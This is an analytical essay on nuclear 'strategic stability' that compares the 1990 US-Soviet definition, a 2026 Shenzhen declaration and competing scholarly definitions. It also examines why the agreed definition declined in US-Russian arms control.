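| Make forces more open and predictable | "Predictability in the strategic sphere" | No mention |
| Reduce the risk of war, above all nuclear war | Kept as a goal | Nuclear war "must never be fought" |
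| Prevent the spread of nuclear weapons | No mention | A subject for dialogue |
| Begin new arms talks at "the earliest practical date" | Dialogue to prepare for arms control | Dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date |

None of the criteria for a stable force survived in the Shenzhen text, so a reader cannot use it to tell a stabilizing missile from a destabilizing one. That was still possible with the 1990 text, although its drafters had also got past their disagreements by deleting words.

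The four numbered points are probably not a definition of "strategic stability". They follow the phrase without any stated connection to it, and the leaders may simply have listed whatever they could agree on. Reading the points as a definition would stretch the term to cover diesel fuel and the immunity of presidents. Only the fourth point relates to the concept as the superpowers used it in 1990.

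Both sides left issues out of the declaration. Putin and Xi had condemned Golden Dome in a joint statement in May, but they dropped the subject in Shenzhen. Trump has wanted a three-way treaty on nuclear reductions since his first term, but the declaration does not mention one. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that China has consistently rejected the idea because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. China's presence also makes the old criteria harder to revive, because the 1990 text assumed two forces of roughly equal size and Croucher puts China's at a little over 600 warheads.

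Croucher was scathing about the result. He noted that the promised dialogue had no date, venue or agenda, and that the five permanent members of the Security Council had repeated the line about nuclear war 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, called the reaffirmation "positive" but told Reuters that it needed to lead to disarmament diplomacy.

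Croucher's criticism is deserved, but it overlooks a change in Moscow's position. Since 2023 Moscow had refused to discuss nuclear arms control while the United States supported Ukraine, and as late as September it had maintained that conditions were not right. In Shenzhen, Putin agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks even though the war was still going on and the declaration did not mention it. He may have felt able to agree because the declaration refers to "reducing nuclear risks" and not to limits on weapons, so he can keep his conditions for limits. At his news conference afterward, he acknowledged that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and added that nobody would have to comply with it.

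## Scholars on narrow and broad definitions

In Shenzhen, three governments committed themselves to strategic stability without defining it. Scholars do define it, but they disagree about what the concept is for and which weapons and policies it covers. These are separate questions, since Acton gives the concept a narrower purpose than almost anyone else in the debate but still counts many weapons as relevant to it.

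### Acton's definition

Acton calls a deterrence relationship stable if neither side "has or perceives an incentive to change its force posture" because it fears that the other would be the first to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. A change of posture can range from sending a submarine to sea to firing a missile. By this definition, a government does not disturb stability if it builds missiles for prestige or uses a nuclear weapon because its army is losing.

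On this definition, crisis stability and arms-race stability are the same problem on different timescales. A state that fears a first strike does whatever it has time to do:

| Time needed | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds to days | Use nuclear weapons first | No actual case, but Soviet war plans of the 1960s relied on pre-empting an American attack |
| Hours or days | Raise alert levels | In August 1978 the United States dispersed aircraft from five bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came close to the East Coast |
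| Months or years | Redeploy existing weapons | Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 |
| Years | Build more weapons, or ones that are harder to destroy | Mobile missiles and missile submarines |

Recent American work does not always use Acton's definition of strategic stability. In their 2026 study of Golden Dome, Lair and colleagues considered extra Russian warheads a fairly harmless response to orbital interceptors. Under Acton's definition, a Russian build-up motivated by fear of a first strike would itself be a form of instability, though perhaps a mild one.

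Acton leaves out other motives for nuclear use mainly because they need different remedies. If a state fears a first strike, protecting its forces, hardening its command posts and improving its warning systems all help. If it might use nuclear weapons because its army is weak, narrowing the conventional gap or convincing its leaders that nobody plans to overthrow them would help more.

The remedies can also conflict. Some American strategists want the United States to be able to destroy a smaller country's nuclear forces, so that a leader facing defeat could not use them to force Washington to back down. They accept that this might put those forces on a hair trigger, but think the benefit outweighs the risk. Acton does not take a side, but argues that if "stability" means the absence of every reason for first use, supporters and opponents of this capability can both claim to be promoting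 it, which obscures the trade-off.

His definition has a narrow purpose but still covers interceptors and conventional weapons, including those that attack only the systems a country needs to operate its nuclear forces. A government's fear of these weapons counts even if it is technically unfounded, because a mistaken fear can also lead the government to disperse its missiles. Moscow can therefore raise concerns about American cruise missiles and interceptors within the narrow definition, and Washington can respond with evidence about what these weapons can do.

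The main weakness of Acton's definition is that it depends on motives, and governments usually have more than one. Russia may have wanted a new heavy missile because it feared American interceptors, because its missile industry needed work, or because it wanted to look like a superpower. An analyst who applies the definition has to estimate how much the fear mattered. The 1990 criteria are easier to apply because analysts can count the warheads on a missile.

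### Whether weapons cause wars

Wohlstetter, whose bomber study did much to start this line of thought, later criticized it. In 1988 he and Stephen Prowse argued that the concept rested on the false belief that countries attack each other mainly because they wrongly expect to be attacked. More than two decades later David Yost, an American scholar, similarly criticized treating force posture as "the decisive factor" in decisions to go to war.

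Acton answers them with the same argument he used to defend Schelling, that the theory was not meant to explain why wars start. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that crisis instability "can interact with political conflict" but that arms controllers never expected it to cause a war by itself.

The Russian arms control specialist Alexei Arbatov, who took part in the START negotiations, gives weapons a larger role in the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019). Adapting Clausewitz's description of war as the continuation of politics by other means, he describes global nuclear war as the continuation of military doctrine and weapons' technical specifications, because leaders in a crisis must choose among plans that officers and engineers prepared long before. Russia's heaviest missiles, for example, are too large to be mobile, and their silos are vulnerable.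 If Russian planners think they need those missiles to inflict enough damage, the president has to fire them before an attack arrives. Arbatov convincingly explains how a crisis could end in nuclear war, but Yost was asking why the crisis would start.

Yost also argues that Soviet leaders did not share the American idea of stability. They kept building missiles in the 1970s, when they could already retaliate, and prepared to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage. Acton replies that an opponent with such plans is the one that most needs reassurance, because it may strike first if it thinks an attack is coming. He adds that the United States could improve stability without Soviet agreement, as it did by building missile submarines.

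Acton proposes a different test for the build-up itself, which is whether states that fear for their forces *start* building, as the Soviet Union did after the crises of 1961 and 1962. The test is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a build-up that follows a scare counts as support and one that continues without a scare is attributed to other causes. Acton has therefore shown that fear of a first strike is one cause of arms races, but not how large a cause it is.

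A third critic, Frank Harvey, thought that Russia's economic ties with the West had made a large conflict increasingly unlikely, and that trade was a better guide to relations than military competition. His argument has held up the worst of the critics' arguments, because trade did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine, and the invasion made the military balance more important again.

### Arbatov's extension of the 1990 text

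The strategic balance had improved greatly by 2019 when measured against the 1990 criteria. Arbatov calculates that the ratio of warheads to delivery vehicles had fallen from 5:1 to 2:1, and that the share of weapons on submarines and mobile launchers had risen from 30–40 percent to 60–70 percent. He cites models in which an attacker could destroy at most half of the other side's forces and would use 20 percent more weapons than it destroyed. If each side started with 1,000 weapons, the attacker would use 600 to destroy 500, leaving it with 400 against the other side's 500.

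Arbatov thinks the danger of nuclear war was much greater in 2019 than in the late 1980s. He blames plans for limited nuclear strikes, missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and new threats to warning and command systems. He would extend the purpose of the 1990 definition so that the two countries removed incentives for "any use of nuclear weapons", not only for a first strike. He rejects definitions that amount to "wishful thinking for international peace and harmony".

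Bogdanov (2022), in *Стратегическая стабильность*, a Russian history of the concept, makes the best argument for extending it. He examines a proposal for limited nuclear war published in 2014 by Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon official in charge of the nuclear strategy review. Colby suggested confining nuclear strikes, at least at first, to military targets in the area of the original war and avoiding the enemy's leadership, strategic forces and command systems. There would then be a nuclear war even though both sides kept their ability to retaliate, as the 1990 criteria require. Bogdanov adds that states seem to take more interest in limited strikes when they are more confident that their main forces would survive.

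Extending the definition also changes the assessment of missile defense. Like the Strategic Posture Commission of 2023, Bogdanov sees a use for limited defenses against small attacks. He reasons that these would force an attacker to fire more warheads to get through, which is a more frightening decision.

Acton would exclude most of these scenarios, unless the state used the weapon because it feared a nuclear attack. But he and Arbatov disagree more about the definition than about policy. To deter conventional attack, Arbatov recommends adequate conventional forces or, better, a treaty limiting them, which is the kind of separate remedy Acton has in mind. Still, Lavrov's 2011 complaint about conventional imbalances is a legitimate subject for strategic stability talks under Arbatov's definition but belongs elsewhere under Acton's.

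### A concept for two countries

Savelyev limits the concept to relations between the United States and Russia. He argues that it requires two states that consider each other potential enemies and have roughly equal strategic forces. Russia and China could not adopt a text like the 1990 one without implying that each contemplates nuclear war with the other. For a US-Chinese version, Washington would have to recognize China as a strategic equal, and Beijing would have to accept that others might see it as a possible nuclear aggressor. Savelyev allows a purely theoretical exception for India and Pakistan.

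He is probably right about the diplomacy, as the empty wording of the Shenzhen declaration suggests, but his requirement of equality is harder to defend. Suslov, who also considers the 1990 understanding nearly obsolete, points out that it called for assured retaliation, not parity, and that the United States and China deter each other without parity.

Bogdanov explains why people came to confuse parity with strategic stability. From the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, most missiles carried one rather inaccurate warhead, so equal numbers were enough to make a disarming strike hopeless. With MIRVs, equal numbers were no longer enough, because whichever side struck first had the advantage. A third large arsenal makes parity itself impossible. Three countries with 1,500 warheads each are equal, but each faces 3,000 if the other two act together.

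Savelyev's rule also excludes some of the cases where fear of a first strike is greatest, because a country with a few vulnerable weapons has more reason to worry than a superpower. China's nuclear alert of October 1969 is a clear example of instability under Acton's definition, but Savelyev's would exclude it, since Chinese forces were so much weaker than Soviet ones.

Bogdanov separates the principle of strategic stability, that each side can retaliate in every realistic scenario, from the working rules that governments derive from it. Mathematicians would call the principle "non-constructive", because it describes a condition without explaining how to reach it. The working rules have to change as weapons change. Parity served as the rule for a few years, and the 1990 criteria then addressed MIRVs with some success. The average Soviet land-based missile carried 4.73 warheads in 1991, and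 the average Russian one carried 2.58 in 2021.

Bogdanov proposes a "cluster" of parallel agreements on different weapons, some stricter than others, around a successor to New START. He also wants to ban some kinds of long-range weapon that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. He objects that broad definitions usually produce a wish list for international relations, not measures that demonstrably keep deterrence stable. This distinction weakens much of the Russian case against the 1990 definition, because its critics often call parity or the treaties obsolete, not the aim of removing first-strike incentives.

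### Proposals to widen or replace it

Zolotarev (2017), in *Strategic Stability Revisited*, argues that a concept based on mutual assured destruction has become an obstacle to further reductions. He writes that extending the concept to China could lead to the absurd result that the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all need equal arsenals, but this result follows only if stability requires parity.

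Zolotarev prefers "mutually assured security", an idea he takes from his colleague Sergei Rogov. Under this arrangement, political leaders would no longer need nuclear deterrence in their relations with each other. Their armed forces would still plan for nuclear war, and the two governments would exchange information to make nuclear use less likely. Zolotarev keeps the lack of any motive to use nuclear weapons "at the heart" of stability, so he retains more of the 1990 text than the term suggests.

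The proposal has the same problem as George W. Bush's new framework of 2001. Both depend on good relations, but a theory of stable deterrence is useful mainly to countries that need to deter each other, and those countries cannot count on good relations. Five years before Russia invaded Ukraine, Zolotarev saw no objective political need for deterrence between Russia and the United States in the foreseeable future.

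In *Strategic Stability in the Changing World*, Trenin (2019) considers the 1990 definition still valid but "no longer sufficient". He wants a new one to cover ways of preventing any military confrontation between nuclear-armed states, the management of great-power and regional rivalries, restraint in deployments and doctrine, and crisis communications. This is a sensible list of things that reduce the risk of nuclear war, but as a definition it mixes the condition that governments want with the methods for achieving it. For example, a hotline may help to preserve stability, but two countries with a hotline can still have very unstable forces.

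Karaganov and Suslov (2019) go further in *The New Understanding and Ways to Strengthen Multilateral Strategic Stability*, arguing that nuclear powers are unlikely to start a war deliberately but increasingly likely to stumble into one, and that traditional arms limits have become ineffective or even senseless. According to Bogdanov, they would replace strict arms control with political dialogue among several countries. Their report grew out of a meeting that Karaganov directed at the Russian Foreign Ministry in May 2019, though they took sole responsibility for its content.

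Other Russian specialists objected. PIR Center's *Russia's views on strategic stability* warns that the risks are too high to hope that multilateral stability will emerge by itself. Arbatov thinks the alternative to difficult negotiations is an unrestricted arms race, not a discussion club. The critics are more convincing about talks without commitments, which can go on for decades without changing anyone's forces. But Karaganov and Suslov are right that limits on missiles do little to prevent an accidental clash between ships or aircraft, and a narrow definition does not cover such a clash.

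### A survey of Russian experts

*What Factors Affect Strategic Stability?* (Savelyev and Alexandria, 2022) reports a survey of Russian specialists conducted in December 2021, two months before the invasion of Ukraine. Savelyev and Alexandria invited 24 experts, and 20 answered, including four generals. At least a third of the 20 had taken part in official arms control negotiations. The experts answered anonymously and did not know who else was participating. Each named the factors that affected strategic stability, ranked them, and assessed their influence in 2022, 2026 and 2036. Nineteen experts gave 127 answers in total, which Savelyev and Alexandria grouped into 20 factors. The other expert saw no threats to stability except accidents and technical failures.

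| Factor | Experts naming it | Ranked it first | "Significant" in 2022 | In 2026 | In 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space weapons | 18 | 9 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Precision weapons | 17 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| Missile defense | 16 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Cyber weapons | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Third countries' nuclear weapons | 15 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| Non-strategic nuclear weapons | 15 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Conflict between leading powers, including over Ukraine | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

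Sixteen experts named missile defense, but none thought it was having a significant effect in 2022, even though Moscow had long made it a condition for further cuts. None wanted to restore the strict limits of the ABM Treaty. Fewer than half named political conflict, but everyone who did considered it significant at the time.

Savelyev and Alexandria inferred from the number of factors named that the experts disagreed about the meaning of strategic stability. They did not ask the experts how they defined it. The inference is weak because people who share a narrow definition, such as Acton's, can still list many weapons. The six most frequently named factors are all weapons that could affect a first strike or the retaliation for it. The eight experts who named political conflict are better evidence of a broader view, but some may have meant only that conflict makes dangerous weapons more dangerous.

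The sample is also small, and the two scholars chose it themselves. Savelyev has long doubted that missile defense is destabilizing, and because the respondents were anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether they were typical. Still, the respondents proposed surprisingly similar remedies. Only one of their 113 recommendations was a military-technical response to other countries' weapons, and nearly all the rest involved negotiation, openness or restraint.

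### Three test cases

To show how the definitions differ, the table applies seven of them to a conventional strike on an early-warning radar, a cyber intrusion into a nuclear command system, and the enlargement of an alliance without any new weapons.

| Definition | Strike on a radar | Intrusion into nuclear command | Alliance enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acton: no fear of a nuclear first strike | Breach | Breach | Breach only if it creates that fear |
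| US-Soviet statement of 1990 | Breach by implication | Breach by implication | No breach |
| Arbatov: no incentive for any nuclear use | Breach | Breach | Breach if it makes nuclear use more likely |
| Savelyev: the 1990 concept, for two countries only | Breach between the US and Russia | Breach between the US and Russia | No breach |
| Zolotarev: mutually assured security | Breach | Breach | Breach if it revives the need for deterrence |
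| Absence of armed conflict, Warner's second sense | Breach | No breach | No breach |
| Russian-Chinese statement of 2016 | Breach | Breach | Breach |

Arbatov lists radars among the targets that ordinary cruise missiles could already destroy, even in a regional war. Losing a radar would leave Russia's missiles intact, but Moscow would have less time and poorer evidence for deciding whether a nuclear attack had begun. Six of the definitions can explain why losing a radar matters more than losing a barracks, at least in a war between the United States and Russia, but a definition based on armed conflict cannot, because under it both strikes breach stability equally.

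Zolotarev wants governments to declare that an attack on any part of their nuclear infrastructure is unacceptable and will provoke a pre-emptive strike. This threat might deter a deliberate attack, but entanglement makes accidental attacks likely, and after one of those the declaration would push both sides toward firing first.

The cyber case shows that a broader definition does not always cover more. Spying inside a command network is not armed conflict, so it does not breach stability in Warner's second sense, though it may be more dangerous than a border skirmish. The victim often cannot tell whether the intruder wants to read launch orders or block them. RAND counts both cyber espionage and cyberattacks among the sources of escalatory pressure in a crisis. A victim that never discovers the intrusion feels no pressure, but Acton's wording still applies because a state can have an incentive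 to protect its forces without perceiving it. Most of the experts in the Russian survey favored dialogue and unilateral pledges on cyber weapons, and hardly any mentioned a binding treaty.

Even supporters of a narrow definition disagree about alliance enlargement. If enlargement brings no new missiles, interceptors or bases, it makes a first strike no easier. Acton's definition is difficult to apply here because it includes the word "perceives", and any government can say that it feels threatened. One can at least ask whether that government has explained how enlargement would help an enemy attack its nuclear forces, and whether it has changed those forces in response.

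Under Arbatov's extension, whether NATO enlargement undermines strategic stability depends on the conventional balance. A new member adds its army to the alliance, which might lead Russia to rely more on nuclear weapons. Zolotarev makes this argument directly, writing that the conditions for Russian nuclear use depend on the dividing lines in Europe and on whether NATO treats Russia as an adversary. Evidence such as the number and location of the new member's troops matters under both positions, but not under the 2016 Russian-Chinese definition, which treats enlargement itself as a breach of stability.

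## Why the agreed definition did not last

Russian and American scholars who want to replace the 1990 definition often argue that it no longer suits a changed world. That is one of at least five explanations for its decline, and each fits some episodes better than others. In the table, "the stronger side" means the side with greater economic and conventional military strength, because American and Russian nuclear forces stayed roughly equal.

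| Episode | Stronger side | Technology in dispute | What the text left vague | What Washington wanted | What Moscow wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement, 1990 | United States | SDI; heavy and MIRVed missiles | The "appropriate relationship" of offense and defense | Fewer MIRVed land-based missiles, freedom to build defenses | Limits on defenses, lower military spending |
| START II, 1993 | United States | MIRVed land-based missiles | Little | A ban on those missiles | Equal totals at lower cost |
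| Theater defense agreements, 1997 | United States | Fast interceptors | What poses a "realistic threat" to nuclear forces | Theater defenses | An intact ABM Treaty |
| ABM withdrawal and Moscow Treaty, 2001–02 | United States | A national defense with no chosen design | How to count warheads | No limits on defense | Binding cuts and some rules on defense |
| New START, 2010 | United States | Interceptors in Europe; conventional long-range missiles | The word "current" | Inspections and lower totals | Recognition that defenses affect offensive cuts |
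| Dialogue, 2021–22 | United States, though Russia was massing troops near Ukraine | Precision weapons, interceptors, new Russian delivery systems | The agenda of an "integrated" dialogue | Limits on all warheads | The security equation, then an end to NATO enlargement |
| Expiry of New START and Shenzhen, 2026 | United States, with China rising | Golden Dome | The whole concept | A deal covering China and all Russian weapons | One more year of the old limits |

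The American aim in the last row comes from a speech Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave in Geneva on February 6, 2026, the day after New START expired. According to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026), he refused agreements that restrict one side more than another but did not reject arms control itself.

Each government abandoned the part of the 1990 text that restricted its own forces. The United States stopped negotiating about missile defenses, and Russia kept heavy land-based missiles with many warheads.

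### Unequal power

If unequal power explains why the agreed definition did not last, we would expect the stronger country to set the terms and change them once they became inconvenient, and the weaker one to complain. The events of 2001 and 2002 fit this pattern. Bush could leave the ABM Treaty with few consequences, and Putin could only ask for something to replace it.

Soviet weakness seems to be only part of the reason Moscow accepted criteria in the 1990 statement that were aimed at its strongest missiles. If it were the only reason, Washington would probably have defended criteria that served it well, and Moscow would probably have dropped them as it recovered. Instead, Washington kept every such criterion out of the Moscow Treaty while Russia was still weak. Weakness also does not explain why Soviet foreign ministry experts thought their own country's silo-based missiles were destabilizing.

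New START is the strongest evidence against this explanation. The United States was still much stronger than Russia in 2010, yet it accepted equal limits, inspections of its own bases and a preamble that Russia could cite when objecting to American interceptors.

A more specific version of the argument holds that Russian nuclear strategy changes with the balance of conventional forces. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Russian General Staff modeled a campaign in which conventional strikes destroyed a quarter of Russia's strategic forces in the Far East within three days. NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 made such a campaign seem more plausible. Russia had few precision weapons of its own, so it relied on the threat of early nuclear use. In an exercise that year, its forces simulated strikes with nuclear cruise missiles, and its 2000 military doctrine allowed a nuclear response to large-scale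 conventional attack in situations "critical to the national security" of Russia.

As the army improved, or expected to improve, Moscow raised its threshold for using nuclear weapons in 2010 and gave conventional missiles a larger role in deterrence in 2014. It loosened its conditions for nuclear use in 2024, after heavy setbacks in Ukraine, which also fits the pattern. Russia's continued building of shorter-range nuclear weapons as its conventional forces grew fits less well. It kept building them partly because most of its new missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

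Russia's conventional military weakness explains its nuclear doctrine better than it explains its definition of stability. If weakness had led Moscow to widen the definition, the broadest versions should date from around 2000, when Russia was weaker. The 2000 doctrine listed attempts to undermine "global and regional stability" among the threats to Russia, so this vocabulary predates the doctrines of 2010 and 2014. But in negotiations that year, Moscow was mainly trying to save the ABM Treaty. Lavrov's demand about conventional imbalances came in 2011 and the very broad statement with China in 2016, both while Russia was rearming. As Russia grew stronger, Moscow may have felt able to ask for more.

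### New technology

Bogdanov argues that new political, technical and strategic factors have eroded the 1990 criteria. If technology was the main cause, disputes should have begun when new weapons appeared and been about weapons the drafters had not considered.

New technology may explain the disputes over precision weapons and cyberattacks, but it does not explain the longest dispute, which was over missile defense. The drafters of 1990 had already been arguing about SDI for seven years, and they instructed future negotiators to take the "development of new technologies" into account. The strongest evidence against this explanation is the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The George W. Bush administration had not yet chosen a missile defense design, so no particular invention forced it to leave.

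Podvig (2012) doubts that technology has ever settled such questions. In the late 1970s, American officials worried so much about the vulnerability of silos that they planned to move the MX (Peacekeeper) missile between sites. The United States then put it in ordinary silos, which were as vulnerable as before, and the controversy died down. Podvig concludes that governments usually resolve problems of strategic stability by deciding they are no longer problems.

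The US government ignored this weakness when it wanted to deploy the Peacekeeper, but that does not mean the weakness was imaginary or that officials forgot about it. Ten years after the controversy, the United States agreed in START II to give up the missile, and American generals defended the treaty by pointing to the danger of MIRVed missiles in silos.

Every new weapon gave each side another issue to insist on in negotiations and made a comprehensive deal harder to reach. New technology contributed less to the breakdown of the agreed definition itself.

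### Ambiguity from the start

If the definition failed because its wording was vague, the two governments should have argued mainly over the vague clauses and kept to the precise ones. They did argue mainly over the vague clauses. In 1990 they did not define an "appropriate relationship" between offense and defense, and they argued about it in nearly every later episode.

Research on international norms, or shared expectations about how states should behave, suggests why the agreed definition did not last. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) argue that abstract norms cause more disputes about how to apply them than precise norms do, especially if they require states to do something rather than refrain from it. The defense clause of 1990 was abstract and required action, since it called on the two sides to "implement" a relationship that it did not describe.

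Precise wording did not ensure that an agreement would last. START II's ban on land-based MIRVs specified even the depth of concrete in converted silos, but the treaty never entered into force. The United States left the ABM Treaty because it clearly prohibited a defense of the whole national territory, though it was vague about theater defenses. New START contained a deliberately ambiguous sentence on defenses, and both sides still met its limits on time.

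Precise wording prevents some arguments about what a rule means, but it does not give a government a reason to keep a rule it has come to dislike.

### Parity and status

Suslov argues that Russia's attachment to strategic stability is mainly political. Russia used the concept to preserve its standing as a great power and its numerical parity with the United States, since nuclear weapons were the only field in which it still equaled the United States and far exceeded every other country.

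If Suslov is right, Russia would object to American advantages even where they do not threaten its ability to retaliate, prefer a weak treaty to none, and resist sharing its special position with China. He finds evidence of all three. In the early 2010s, Moscow made limits on precision weapons a condition for further cuts, although he thinks those weapons could hardly have destroyed a significant part of Russia's nuclear forces at the time. In his account, Moscow was trying to prevent a general military imbalance. Yeltsin signed START II before the first START had entered into force, partly because he did not want to look less important than Gorbachev. When the first Trump administration proposed bringing China into the talks, Moscow disliked the idea partly because it would lose its place as Washington's only partner.

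Calculations of surviving warheads cannot explain why Russian officials protested so strongly against defenses that many Russian experts considered harmless, but concern for status can. However, that concern is hard to distinguish from the caution any general staff might feel about future defenses.

Suslov also overstates how consistently Russia valued parity. In 1992 Yeltsin publicly blamed "ominous parity" for Russia's poverty, although the treaty he then signed set equal limits.

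Russia's suspension of New START in 2023 is the strongest evidence against the status explanation. A government that valued its nuclear partnership with Washington so highly would have been reluctant to give up the inspections and talks that made the partnership visible. The European Leadership Network's *In Russia's perceived war with the West, arms control is collateral damage* describes Russian disinterest in arms control as increasingly entrenched. In Shenzhen, Putin then agreed to a dialogue that included China. Sitting beside Trump and Xi may also confer status, as a defender of Suslov could reply, but the explanation predicts very little if both an exclusive dialogue and a shared one count as evidence for it.

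It also concerns only one of the two countries. Russian pride cannot explain why the United States left the ABM Treaty.

### Domestic politics

If domestic politics was decisive, governments should have changed their positions after elections, and legislatures should have blocked agreements. The 1990s fit this very well, since the Duma delayed START II for years and the Senate never approved the 1997 agreements on theater defense. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration* (2026) adds that national security was not the main reason the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

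Podvig makes a similar argument about Moscow. He notes that Soviet and Russian leaders put aside their objections to missile defense when it suited them: in 1991 for START, after the September 11 attacks for better relations with Washington, and in 2010 for New START. He argues that Russia revived the objections after 2010 because it needed a cover for modernizing its nuclear forces.

His chronology is mostly right, but "put aside" is too strong. When Moscow signed START I in 1991 and New START in 2010, it warned in writing that it might withdraw because of American missile defenses. It signed both treaties anyway, which shows that it could accept the missile defenses of the time.

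Domestic politics is less useful for explaining what did not change in American policy. After Clinton, no president of either party offered Moscow binding limits on the number of American interceptors. The Senate's resistance may explain part of this, but by 2010 the Obama administration itself intended only to explain its defenses to Moscow. Russia's position did change, although Putin has dominated its politics since 2000. Moscow moved from defending the ABM Treaty to the broad definition of 2016, and then back toward a narrower one in early 2021.

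The dialogue of 2021 and 2022 counts most clearly against the domestic explanation, because neither legislature had anything to reject. The talks ended when Russia invaded Ukraine, and the other explanations don't predict this well either. Dvorkin (2019), in *Preserving Strategic Stability Amid U.S.-Russian Confrontation*, had blamed the crisis of strategic stability on mistrust, the long absence of dialogue and disputes over global and regional issues. The invasion made all of these much worse, and none of them comes from the wording of the definition or the weapons it covered.

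### Applying a rule and rejecting it

The five explanations treat the decline as one process, but the two governments were not always disagreeing about the same thing. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann distinguish disputes over how to apply a norm from disputes over whether it is valid. Disputes over application are normal and can strengthen a norm by making it more precise. After a cyclone struck Myanmar in 2008, for example, France's foreign minister wanted to invoke the international responsibility to protect people from atrocities. Other governments refused, which established that the norm does not generally cover natural disasters. Disputes over validity are more dangerous, as when states that once argued about how to carry out the ban on commercial whaling began to question the ban itself.

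The negotiations of the 1990s over theater defenses were a dispute of the first kind. The two sides accepted that some defenses threatened the ability to retaliate but disagreed about which ones, and they settled on a test limit of 5 kilometers per second. The table places the other episodes on the same scale.

| Episode | Criteria for offensive forces | Relationship of offense and defense |
|---|---|---|
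| 1990 | Application: whose missiles to cut first | Application: which relationship is appropriate |
| START II, 1993–2002 | Application, in a ban that never took effect | Application: whether the ban is safe if defenses grow |
| Theater defenses, 1997 | Not at issue | Application: which interceptors count as strategic |
| 2001–02 | Washington drops them | Washington rejects mutual vulnerability as a basis for stability |
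| New START, 2010 | Each side chooses its own forces | Application by the presidents; the Senate rejects further limits |
| 2021–22 | Application, until Moscow ties arms control to NATO | Application, on the same condition |
| 2025–26 | Silence | Washington seeks a defense against its peers; silence in Shenzhen |

Both countries went back and forth. Bush rejected the principle in 2001, but in 2010 Obama and Medvedev were again discussing how to apply it. Russia's 2016 statement with China challenged the 1990 definition, but its security equation of early 2021 was mainly about how to apply that definition.

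Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect a norm to decay when states question its validity and dispute it constantly, without even a temporary settlement. The first condition was met in 2001, but New START then settled the dispute for over a decade. Both conditions have been met since about 2023. *International Norm Disputes* (2023), a later comparison of six norms, reaches a similar conclusion and also examines why states start to reject a norm. The relative power of the challengers mattered in its two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. In the four modern cases, the cause was a perception that international institutions were procedurally unfair. The American rejection of 2001 looks more like the historical cases, and Russia's later complaints that Washington had changed the rules unilaterally are closer to the modern ones, though no institution governed strategic stability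 as a whole.

The comparison is limited because most norms in this research apply to many states, so the others can condemn a violator and preserve the norm. The 1990 definition had two parties, and when one stopped accepting a criterion, only the other could object. Another school of norm research, described in Duck of Minerva's *Indeterminacy, Uncertain Contexts and the Dual Nature of Norms*, holds that even outright rejection can help settle a norm's meaning, because governments usually explain what they are rejecting. Bush, for example, explained to Putin why he wanted to leave the ABM Treaty.

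On this view, ignoring the 1990 criteria may be worse than rejecting them, and nobody in Shenzhen mentioned them. The phrase "strategic stability" remains popular, however. According to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat to stability*, Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", days before Xi joined Putin in condemning Golden Dome.

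Practical cooperation lasted much longer than agreement on principles, so it evidently did not depend on a shared definition of stability. After Bush's rejection in 2001, the two countries kept reducing their forces for years, and The Moscow Times reports that they exchanged more than 10,000 notifications under New START. Even after suspending its participation in the treaty, Russia notified Washington of ballistic missile launches, including the intermediate-range missile it fired at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

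### Whether the two sides ever agreed

A skeptic would say that the two countries never agreed in the first place. The best evidence for this comes from research on American counterforce policy. *The Revolution that Failed*, by the political scientist Brendan Green, examines American decisions between 1969 and 1979 (discussed in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021, *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*). By then both superpowers could retaliate after an attack, so according to the usual theory, further competition was pointless. Green argues that American leaders kept improving their counterforce weapons because they never trusted this condition to last. New technology might take away their own ability to retaliate or let them threaten the Soviet Union's.

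They used arms control for the same purpose. The United States was better at inventing weapons than at paying for large numbers of them, so it sought agreements that limited the number of weapons but not their quality. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they "increase the problems of verification". An official who wanted both sides to feel secure would have seen harder verification as a drawback.

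The reviewers admire the book but disagree with parts of it. Charles Glaser, whose own work Green criticizes, thinks the nuclear balance was less delicate than Green claims, and questions whether an advantage means much when both sides have large forces. He also thinks Green underestimates the influence of the armed forces. Green replies that in thousands of declassified documents he found little sign that officers blocked arms control, and much evidence that civilian leaders made the decisions.

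The evidence also stops in 1979, so it cannot show what American officials believed in 1990. But the Reagan administration disliked Soviet mobile missiles precisely because they were survivable, which is consistent with Green's account of leaders who valued survivability mainly for their own forces. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues that belief in nuclear superiority has distorted American strategy for decades.

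Podvig finds another reason for doubt in the two sides' very different ideas of how much retaliation was enough. In the early 1980s, American intelligence agencies estimated that after a surprise Soviet attack, the surviving US missiles, submarines or bombers could each destroy about 70 percent of Soviet economic value alone. Washington still worried that this might not deter Moscow. A Soviet document from the late 1980s estimated that Soviet retaliation would destroy about 80 targets in the United States, and its wording suggested confidence that this was adequate.

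The 1990 text did not say how much retaliation had to survive. This omission was as serious as the one about defenses, though the negotiators seem to have argued about it much less. If the Soviet Union needed to hit only 80 targets, with one warhead each, that would have taken less than 1 percent of the more than 10,000 warheads it then had. Moscow would then have had less to fear from a modest missile defense than it claimed. But almost no force would be survivable enough to meet a standard as high as the American one. Podvig suspects that governments adjust the requirement to the number of weapons they have.

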